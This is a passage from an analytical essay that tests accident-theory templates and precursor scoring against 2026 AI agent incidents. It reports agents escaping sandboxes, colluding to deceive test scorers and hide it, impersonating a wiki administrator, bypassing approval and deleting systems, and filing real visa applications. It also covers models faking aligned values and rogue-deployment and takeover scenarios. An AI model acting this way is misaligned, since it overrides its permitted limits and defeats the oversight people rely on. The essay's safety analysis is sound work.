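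One of the dependency cases is closer to Vaughan's idea. A Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He repeatedly broke a rule and was probably reassured when no harm followed. But this was one person's habit, and it didn't involve the reviews and reporting lines that Vaughan studied.

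Wang and colleagues left out failures that arose only among agents or only in how a company handled data, so their taxonomy can't show that cascades or organizational drift are rare.

### Three kinds of misfit

When a template does not match an incident, there are three possible reasons:

- *The template is wrong for the case.* The template should cover the case and the record is detailed enough, but a required stage is missing or in the wrong place. Anthropic's break-ins are an example, because the harm came before the event that made people notice it, which reverses Turner's order.
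- *The record is too thin to tell.* The stage may have occurred, but nobody outside the company can know. The moving baseline at OpenAI is an example.
- *The case is of another kind.* The template was never meant to cover it. A criminal who clones a voice to steal money is an example.

Only the first counts against a template. A thin record is not evidence for or against it, though a template is of little practical use if the records are nearly always too thin to show whether it fits. Cases of another kind limit how much of a database a template can explain, but they don't refute it, just as hijackings don't refute a theory of plane crashes.

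The third category is easy to abuse, because anyone defending a template can say it was never meant to cover an awkward case. Perrow gave reasons for excluding several famous disasters from his theory, but his critics could fairly ask what evidence would have counted against it. A researcher should therefore decide which cases a template covers before coding them. One reasonable rule would include every case where the responsible organization wanted to avoid the harm and had some way to do so.

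### Harm without an accident

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after about ten months of conversations with a Character.AI companion chatbot. Jiao, Chen and colleagues include the case among 1,331 reported incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026). They point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold, so a filter that checks one message at a time would not catch it.

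This case became visible because the child died. A child who becomes isolated over the same period but survives will probably never appear in a database. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, so harm that accumulates is unlikely to be recorded. The OECD's definition also allows for a "circumstance or series of events" (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026), but someone still has to report the circumstance.

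*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites OpenAI figures from 2025 in which about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them would have had these problems without ChatGPT. Measuring how much harm the product did requires comparing its users with similar people who don't use it, which is a job for epidemiologists rather than accident investigators.

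The best reply is that accident theory does not require a sudden accident. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe the "creeping crisis", a threat that grows over a long period, is foreshadowed by smaller events and never gets enough attention from the authorities. Their examples include the AIDS epidemic and the overuse of antibiotics, which has bred resistant bacteria. They keep Turner's incubation period but drop the clear beginning and end. They also describe how authorities can deal with one symptom, after which attention fades and the underlying problem continues to grow.

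The idea of a creeping crisis suits companion chatbots better than Turner's original six stages do. But it is harder to test, because almost any lasting problem could count as a crisis with no clear start or end. Boin and colleagues themselves ask how to tell a creeping crisis from a long-running social problem.

Warning suppression can also occur without a sudden accident. *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021), a book edited by the same three authors, has a chapter about "organized suppression" in the Dutch province of Groningen, where gas extraction caused earthquakes for years. In technology, Kroll and colleagues cite the testimony of Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee. Haugen said that the company's own researchers had found that Instagram's algorithms significantly affected teenage girls' mental health, and that Meta had systematically ignored the findings. If managers dismissed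 the findings without answering them, that would meet the test for suppression, but Haugen's testimony alone cannot establish that they did.

Slow harm therefore does not fit Turner's later stages. It is a different kind of case from those the cascade template describes, and it does not count against the suppression template.

### Systems that work as designed

ShotSpotter is a system of microphones that detects gunfire and alerts the police. After Chicago introduced it in 2016, officers responded to about 70 alerts a day and dispatches doubled, according to an evaluation that Hoffmann cites. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to arrest a suspect when they got there. The alerts took up time that officers would have spent on other calls, and the evaluation did not attribute either change to a malfunction.

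Safety researchers could answer that Leveson's theory covers this case, since she built it around accidents in which nothing breaks. In her terms, the police department was a controller that received feedback late, because the evaluation did not appear until 2024. Analysts using her method might have caught the problem in advance by asking what happens to other calls when an alert comes in.

The cascade template fits Chicago less well. One event clearly led to another there, but the template requires at least two failures, and it is hard to name even one before the late arrivals. The same difficulty came up with the Flash Crash. The simplest way to fix this misfit would be to count harmful interactions as well as failures. The template would then fit more cases, so a researcher would have to check that it did not also fit days when nothing went wrong.

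Starbucks' scheduling software matched shifts to the expected number of customers, which saved the company money but gave staff short notice and weekly hours that varied dramatically. Hoffmann classes the harm as unintentional, reasoning that Starbucks probably did not introduce the software to cause hardship. But Hoffmann assumes good faith in borderline cases unless there is evidence against it, because outsiders rarely know how a company made its decision. If managers knew about the hardship and kept the system for the savings, the case is a conflict of interest between the company and its workers, and an accident template would make the managers' choice look like a mistake.

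### No standard to slip from

Normalization of deviance requires a standard that people depart from. Hoffmann writes that AI standards are still in their infancy and that developers have few agreed methods for making a system safe and reliable. For example, in the case of Character.AI's companion chatbot, Jiao and colleagues name two missing safeguards: a way to direct a user who mentions self-harm to help, and limits on emotionally intimate conversation with a minor. If the company never had those safeguards, they could not have eroded, and the product was unsafe from the start.

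But NASA's engineers also had to work out for themselves how much O-ring damage to accept. Vaughan's sequence concerns limits an organization sets for itself, so the lack of an industry standard doesn't rule out drift.

AI companies and their customers do set such limits. Amazon normally required two people to approve a change to its live systems. In December 2025, an engineer assigned its Kiro coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the second approval. The agent deleted part of the system to recreate it, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues report that this was at least the second such disruption within months, and that Amazon tightened its review rules only afterward. The case includes both a standard and repeated disruptions, but the public account doesn't show whether managers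 had accepted the first disruption as tolerable, so any misfit with the template comes from missing information.

Vaughan's template does not cover cases where there really was no standard. This limits it most for new products, where developers have had the least time to agree on rules.

### A system that keeps changing

The O-rings on Challenger's last flight were much like those on earlier flights, so the damage records at least covered the same kind of part. An AI company can replace a model several times a year, and the new model may have abilities the old one lacked. A safeguard that worked for the old model may not work for the new one, even if nobody has relaxed it.

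Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, treat this as a general weakness of safety techniques. In one common technique, an AI judges another model's answers during training. They know of no demonstration that this works when the judge is much weaker than the model it judges, so a sudden jump in ability between model generations could make the technique fail.

Vaughan's template can miss cases in which the danger grows while the standard stays the same. OpenAI's explanation that it had underestimated the model behind the Hugging Face breach would fit this pattern. A coder looking for waivers or a moving baseline might find none and wrongly conclude that the organization's safety had not changed.

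Older industries have had a version of this problem. Boeing cited the military tanker's record in support of the 737 MAX, so one machine's past success gave false assurance about another. Vaughan's account can accommodate that. But Boeing's engineers chose the changes to MCAS and could have listed them, whereas AI developers often learn what a new model can do only by testing it, and may miss something. Past success can therefore still give false assurance, but the five steps leave out the danger from capabilities developers haven't found, which may matter more than anybody's tolerance. This partial misfit counts against the template.

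### An agent that looks for gaps

The earlier calculation with three barriers, each failing 1 time in 10, assumed that hazards arrive at random. If the barriers are independent, one dangerous event in 1,000 gets through all three on average.

An agent that is trying to get out can need far fewer attempts than a random hazard. Suppose it has a 1 in 10 chance of beating a barrier on each attempt and doesn't have to start again after beating one. It then needs about 10 attempts per barrier, or 30 for three barriers. A fourth barrier would raise the random hazard's average from 1,000 events to 10,000, but the agent's only from 30 attempts to 40.

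| Barriers | Random events before one gets through | Attempts by an agent that keeps its gains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 |

This calculation assumes that nobody stops the agent after its first failed attempts. An alarm that got it stopped then could be far more useful than a fourth barrier. It also leaves out learning, which would help the agent because a failed attempt can show it where not to look. Even after the repairs of July 2026, OpenAI's agents got back on the internet within a day of the tests resuming.

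Barriers against a capable agent may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai checked seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques that are easy to add to current training might fail under the same five conditions. One of those conditions is that the model learns early on to pretend it has the values its developers want. That pretence could get it past several checks.

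Dung and Mai reached these judgments by argument rather than experiment, and call them exploratory. They also left out monitoring and safety tests, the barriers most likely to stop an agent in a sandbox. Their comparison gives good reason to doubt that safeguards are independent, but it doesn't measure how often they fail together.

Safety researchers can reply that intelligent opponents are not new, since banks and prisons have always had to defend against people who look for gaps. Leveson's method can also describe an agent that does not follow its controls. Barrett and colleagues apply it to the example of an agent that flags suspicious conversations for human review. In one scenario, its operators ask it to explain each flag, but the request conflicts with the goal it was trained on, so the agent ignores the request and a threat gets through. In another, the agent has developed a separate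 goal of learning more from the internet and from agents in other systems.

That reply works for describing an accident, but not for estimating its chances. An analyst can write "the agent ignores the instruction" on a map of controls without knowing whether it will happen once in a million tasks or whenever the agent has something to gain. The cascade template also still applies, because an agent that defeats one safeguard and uses the access to attack the next produces a causal sequence. But analysts cannot simply multiply separate failure rates, or assume that a barrier's past record shows how it will do against a better opponent.

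Dung and Mai see a way to make barriers fail more independently. In one technique, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a model that is pretending. The other adjusts the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. By their analysis, the two together would cover nearly all seven weaknesses. But neither clearly protects against a model that behaves well in training and differently elsewhere, and when Dung and Mai wrote, they knew of no demonstration of the first technique in a leading model.

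## Could the templates predict a serious AI failure?

A template can explain accidents well and still predict them poorly. An investigator starts from a failure and looks back for the stages that led to it, but someone trying to predict an accident has to start from the stages, which mostly occur in organizations where nothing goes badly wrong.

In an invented set of 1,000 AI projects, 10 (1 percent) fail badly. Standards drifted before 9 of the 10 failures, and also in 297 (30 percent) of the other 990 projects. An inspector who visited all 1,000 projects would find drift in 306, of which only 9 would fail badly, so finding drift raises the chance of a bad failure from 1 percent to about 3 percent. An investigator who studied only the failures would find drift in 90 percent of them and might think it an excellent warning sign.

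The result depends heavily on how common the pattern is in projects that turn out fine:

| Other projects with the pattern | All projects with the pattern | Bad failures among them | Chance of a bad failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 306 | 9 | 3% |
| 10% | 108 | 9 | 8% |
| 3% | 39 | 9 | 23% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for AI, because researchers lack comparison cases. Repeatedly renewing an exception for a known hole in a sandbox might be rare enough in healthy organizations to be a useful warning sign.

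Combining signs would help if they were independent. In the first row, the pattern triples the odds of failure, so three independent signs of the same strength would raise the chance from 1 percent to about 21 percent. But a company in a hurry is likely to both skip reviews and tolerate departures, so an inspector who has found one learns less from finding the other.

### What 24 safe flights proved

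Companies often rely on the simpler forecast that a system which has worked so far will keep working. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster. If every flight had the same chance *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − *p*)²⁴, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 12 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the record therefore ruled out only loss rates above about 12 percent per flight.

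A quick way to find this limit is to divide 3 by the number of successes, which works well for long records:

| Successes without a loss | Highest loss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support the managers' figure from the flight record alone. The program ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights.

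The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, and other evidence may show that the true rate is much lower. But an AI company with 24 releases and no catastrophe has even weaker evidence than NASA had, because the calculation assumes that every trial carries the same risk, which is not true of successive models, and that someone would notice a failure. If staff would notice only one serious breach in four, 24 releases without a known breach would be compatible with a true rate of up to 47 percent.

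### How the nuclear regulator scores a close call

Nuclear regulators also had too few disasters to learn from, so they began to measure how close lesser events had come to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979. For each event, the program's analysts ask how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong:

1. *Collect.* Plants must report certain failures and shutdowns, normally within 60 days.
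2. *Screen.* Analysts pick out the events that could have brought a plant closer to core damage.
3. *Model.* They enter each event into a model of the plant's safeguards. Equipment that failed counts as failed, and everything else keeps its usual failure rate.
4. *Score.* The model gives the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. For a fault that lasted some time without an emergency, analysts calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage during that time.
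5. *Compare.* A score of at least 1 in 1,000,000 makes the event a precursor. At 1 in 1,000 it is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 1 time in 50, and if both fail, the crew fails to restore power in time 1 time in 10. The chance of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 25,000. If one generator was in pieces for maintenance that day, the chance is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500, and the event is a significant precursor. The core comes through unharmed in both versions, but the second was 50 times as dangerous. (These numbers are invented, and the NRC's models also allow for causes that disable both generators at once.)

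The program's first report, by Minarick and Kukielka in 1982, covered about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. One was the stuck relief valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977, which closely resembled the start of the Three Mile Island accident. The program estimated that the Davis-Besse event had about a 7 percent chance of leading to core damage. This estimate would have been a striking warning, but nobody calculated it until after Three Mile Island.

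The program's forecast of accidents looks less impressive. Minarick and Kukielka estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage for every 1,000 years of reactor operation. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate there would have been at least 7 accidents, but there have been none. The nuclear industry objected at the time that the estimate was much too high. Plants also became safer after Three Mile Island, and the record doesn't show how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

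The scores have been more useful for ranking events. In the two decades after 2002, no event reached 1 in 1,000. The closest, at about 8 in 10,000, was a 2020 windstorm that cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. A regulator can use the ranking to decide where to send staff even if every score is several times too high.

### Do small accidents foretell large ones?

An older method counts minor accidents. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurer Travelers, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew the ratio as a pyramid, and many concluded that reducing the minor accidents at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion. Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check his figures.

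This conclusion has misled companies, because a company can prevent nearly all slips and falls without learning anything about hazards such as the pressure in an oil well. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. In April 2010, managers visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. The well blew out that evening, and 11 workers died.

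Minor accidents may even become more common as deaths fall. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction, years with more accidents tended to have fewer fatal ones. This may be because people report minor accidents more often when they take safety seriously.

Other evidence favors a weaker version of Heinrich's idea. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared near misses, damage and injuries on British railways and found that only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency among the three. Small events can therefore share causes with large ones of the same general kind. Later editions of Heinrich's book limited the ratio to accidents of the same kind, a condition that many of his readers dropped.

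### What AI records could support

Public AI incident databases can't support a ratio like Heinrich's, because minor failures rarely make the news. Some serious ones have also stayed hidden. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, partly by imitating an administrator's account. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for months without disclosing it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

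The weaker idea, that small and large failures share causes, is more promising. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one on a government website and submitted that instead. None of the applications went any further, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

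This arguably resembles the first signs of trouble at OpenAI in May, when an agent could not reach the files its task required and looked for an unauthorized way to get them. If researchers kept finding such workarounds behind both trivial and serious incidents, companies would have good reason to count the trivial ones. The count would need to be per task attempted, since more agents will produce more incidents even if each agent is no more likely to misbehave.

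A program like the NRC's would need compulsory reports, a model of the safeguards and a failure rate for each safeguard. The US government has started work on compulsory reporting. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the process. Hazard analysts have drawn maps of controls for AI companies, which could be a starting point for the model of the safeguards.

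Failure rates are the hardest part of the prediction. Engineers can estimate how often a backup generator fails because they can test it every month and the rate changes little from year to year. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a sandbox will contain a model newer than the sandbox.

Some researchers grade incidents instead. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security and technology policy institute IST, places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale. METR scores incidents for overreach and deception. These grades can help an investigator choose which incident to examine first, but they don't measure how likely the next one is to be worse.

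An analyst may be able to calculate a precursor score when a simple barrier stops an attack. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, told a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker toward the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). A survey of how many similar utilities still use default passwords would give a rough estimate of the chance that the same attack would succeed elsewhere. The analyst would then have to estimate how likely an intruder was to interrupt the water supply. The NRC's method could cover an attack like this, but the accident templates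 don't, because someone intended the harm.

### Can incident counts show a trend?

A researcher could also ignore individual events and watch whether their number is growing. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether the AI Incident Database can support this. They borrowed a method from epidemiologists, who also have to act on counts distorted by late reports, uneven testing and news coverage. Instead of calculating an exact risk, they assign each type of incident to one of six phases:

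- no known cases;
- rare;
- expanding rapidly, without effective controls;
- common and steady, without effective controls;
- common, but with controls that reduce the harm;
- rare, because controls work.

The study does not directly test the templates, because these phases describe a type of harm across society rather than the decline of one organization's standards.

Self-driving cars provide a check on the method because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days and their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules separately to the database's self-driving incidents and to the state's collision reports. The rules assigned both series the same phase in 15.3 percent of 85 months, barely better than the 9.7 percent expected by chance (kappa = 0.062).

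Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had 46 months in the "no known cases" phase, which never occurred in the state's reports. The two sources could have agreed in the other 39 months, and did in 13. They also cover different events: the database includes Teslas with human drivers, and many of the state's collisions never made the news. The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85, so either the dates or the total must be wrong. The exact kappa deserves little weight, but the monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.12.

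Abraham and colleagues report that an expert reading of the database found period boundaries that the statistical methods had missed. The reading identified three events: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, an early Cruise incident in June 2022, and the October 2023 accident that led to Cruise's suspension.

The evidence for this is thin. The researchers did the reading themselves, in a paper that also analyzes the state's data, and their main text gives no score for how well independent experts would agree. They found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, because it would be bad for business. An expert who assumes this has ruled out drift before reading the records. Yet Uber did something close to making its cars less safe in 2017, when it took the second operator out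 of its test cars.

The state's mileage figures show why a rising count can mislead. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the change was not statistically significant. No public source gives the total number of tasks AI agents perform, which would be the equivalent of miles, so nobody can say whether the wave of incidents in 2026 happened because agents became more dangerous or only more numerous.

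### Were the 2026 incidents warning shots?

Many people who study AI agents think the incidents of 2026 are precursors of something worse. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, called them "our warning shots". *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, uses the same phrase and predicts that more significant incidents will follow.

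Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, made the most detailed case in a personal essay. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known incident involved a single agent that edited a test or read an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to deceive a scorer. Compared with those earlier incidents, Cotra thought the breach was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Another jump as large in numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead agents to set up a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that keeps running inside a company without its knowledge. Cotra expected leading agents to be able to do that within about six months.

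Cotra did not predict a takeover in that time. In the scenario, the hidden agents would first disable the systems meant to find them, then recruit newer and more capable models. The company would hand over more and more of its work until the agents effectively ran the company. By then, governments and armed forces might also depend on its systems.

Cotra's "50%" measures distance along a path and is not a probability. To turn the scenario into a forecast, someone would have to estimate the probability of each step. If there were five steps and each had an 80 percent chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would have a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent per step, it would have a 3 percent chance. Both per-step figures are invented, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

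Chris Painter, METR's president, stayed closer to what researchers had observed. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about how AI systems have behaved. The written testimony discusses the breach alongside industry-wide patterns and considers how to anticipate future incidents. At the hearing, Painter called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious goal of cheating on their tests and hiding it. If so, a company that watches only for hacking may miss the next incident, because agents with the same goal could pursue it in another way.

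METR arguably anticipated the breach. According to its June progress report, its report on February and March 2026 concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The July breach matches only partly. OpenAI's staff had launched the agents themselves, but for days they did not know what the agents were doing. METR reached its conclusion by studying models and the systems that monitor them. It did not look for drift or suppressed warnings, which might have indicated where such an incident was most likely.

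Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now forecasts AI development, said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) that about a thousand agents attacked Hugging Face and that companies that automate AI research will have groups hundreds of times larger. He gave that automation about a 50 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028. More agents would mean more opportunities for failure, but their number alone can't show how often they will fail.

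### Reasons not to extrapolate

An increase in severity between two incidents is not enough to show a trend, and researchers saw these two in different detail. They knew the earlier cheating mostly from companies' short descriptions, whereas Cotra and two colleagues could study the agents' transcripts at OpenAI. The later incident may seem more severe partly because researchers could examine it more closely.

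The conditions were also unusual, since OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and set tasks that may have been impossible. Some commentators regard the breach as an engineering failure that anyone should have expected under those conditions. Moody adds that describing agents as "going rogue" treats software as human and obscures other important issues. On this view, companies can correct the conditions, and a forecast based on the old ones will then fail.

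That is a fair objection to predicting any particular date, but it is weaker against the general worry, because companies will keep testing capable models on hard tasks and some of the conditions will return in other forms. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

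If there have been hundreds of unreported incidents and none led to disaster, each incident is less alarming than it looks, but agents also get past their limits far more often than the public record suggests. Cotra also doubts that the next warning will be as clear, since more capable agents could better hide what they did. If so, a year with few or no reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

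Even the causes of known incidents are unsettled. In July, Anthropic described its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), the company revised that diagnosis on August 31 and now identifies two alignment failures, meaning that the models were pursuing the wrong thing. Someone forecasting the next incident from the July diagnosis would have looked for open internet connections, while someone using the August diagnosis would also look for problems in training.

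### Predictions that hold up

A second episode at Davis-Besse shows what a limited forecast can achieve. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in metal nozzles on top of a reactor. The NRC ranked similar plants by how likely they were to have the same problem and asked the highest-ranked plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring, and the NRC allowed the plant to run until mid-February 2002.

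Workers then found that acid leaking from a nozzle had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the reactor's coolant. The precursor program later scored the condition at about 6 in 1,000. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money, a case of production pressure influencing the regulator.

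The NRC correctly predicted which plants needed inspection, but it did not foresee the hole. Nobody knew how much longer the lining would have lasted.

The accident templates can support the same kind of prediction about AI companies. An inspector could prioritize teams that keep renewing an exception to a safety rule, take all their evidence from the people they are supposed to check, or have nobody with the authority to pause a test. Most of these teams will never have a serious accident. But in the invented example at the start, inspecting the 306 projects with drift would cover 9 of the 10 that would fail, and an inspection costs little compared with a serious breach. The inspector should write down the ranking in advance, so that others can check whether the teams at the top had more trouble.

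Halting work costs more, so it requires a stronger signal or a larger possible loss. If a signal means a 3 percent chance of disaster and a halt would certainly prevent it, halting pays when the disaster would cost more than about 33 times as much as the halt. Good candidates are signals that should almost never occur in normal work:

- an agent gets outside its permitted boundary by a route that nobody can explain;
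- an agent alters the records that people use to check its behavior;
- a problem returns after staff thought they had fixed it.

Even these will sometimes be false alarms, especially in a test that asks agents to hack. A company that recorded how often each kind of alert turned out to be harmless could calculate how strong a signal it was. It could then set rules in advance for when to halt work, instead of leaving the decision to whoever is on call.

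The templates can't predict when a failure will happen. Turner's incubation period lasted years at Aberfan and at most about ten weeks at OpenAI, and nothing in the early stages shows how long the rest will take. The templates can't predict severity either, because that depends on what an agent can reach when a safeguard fails. When Anthropic's practice form did not load, the model found a visa application that officials never processed. An inspector who knew everything about the company's safety habits could not have predicted which website the model would find.
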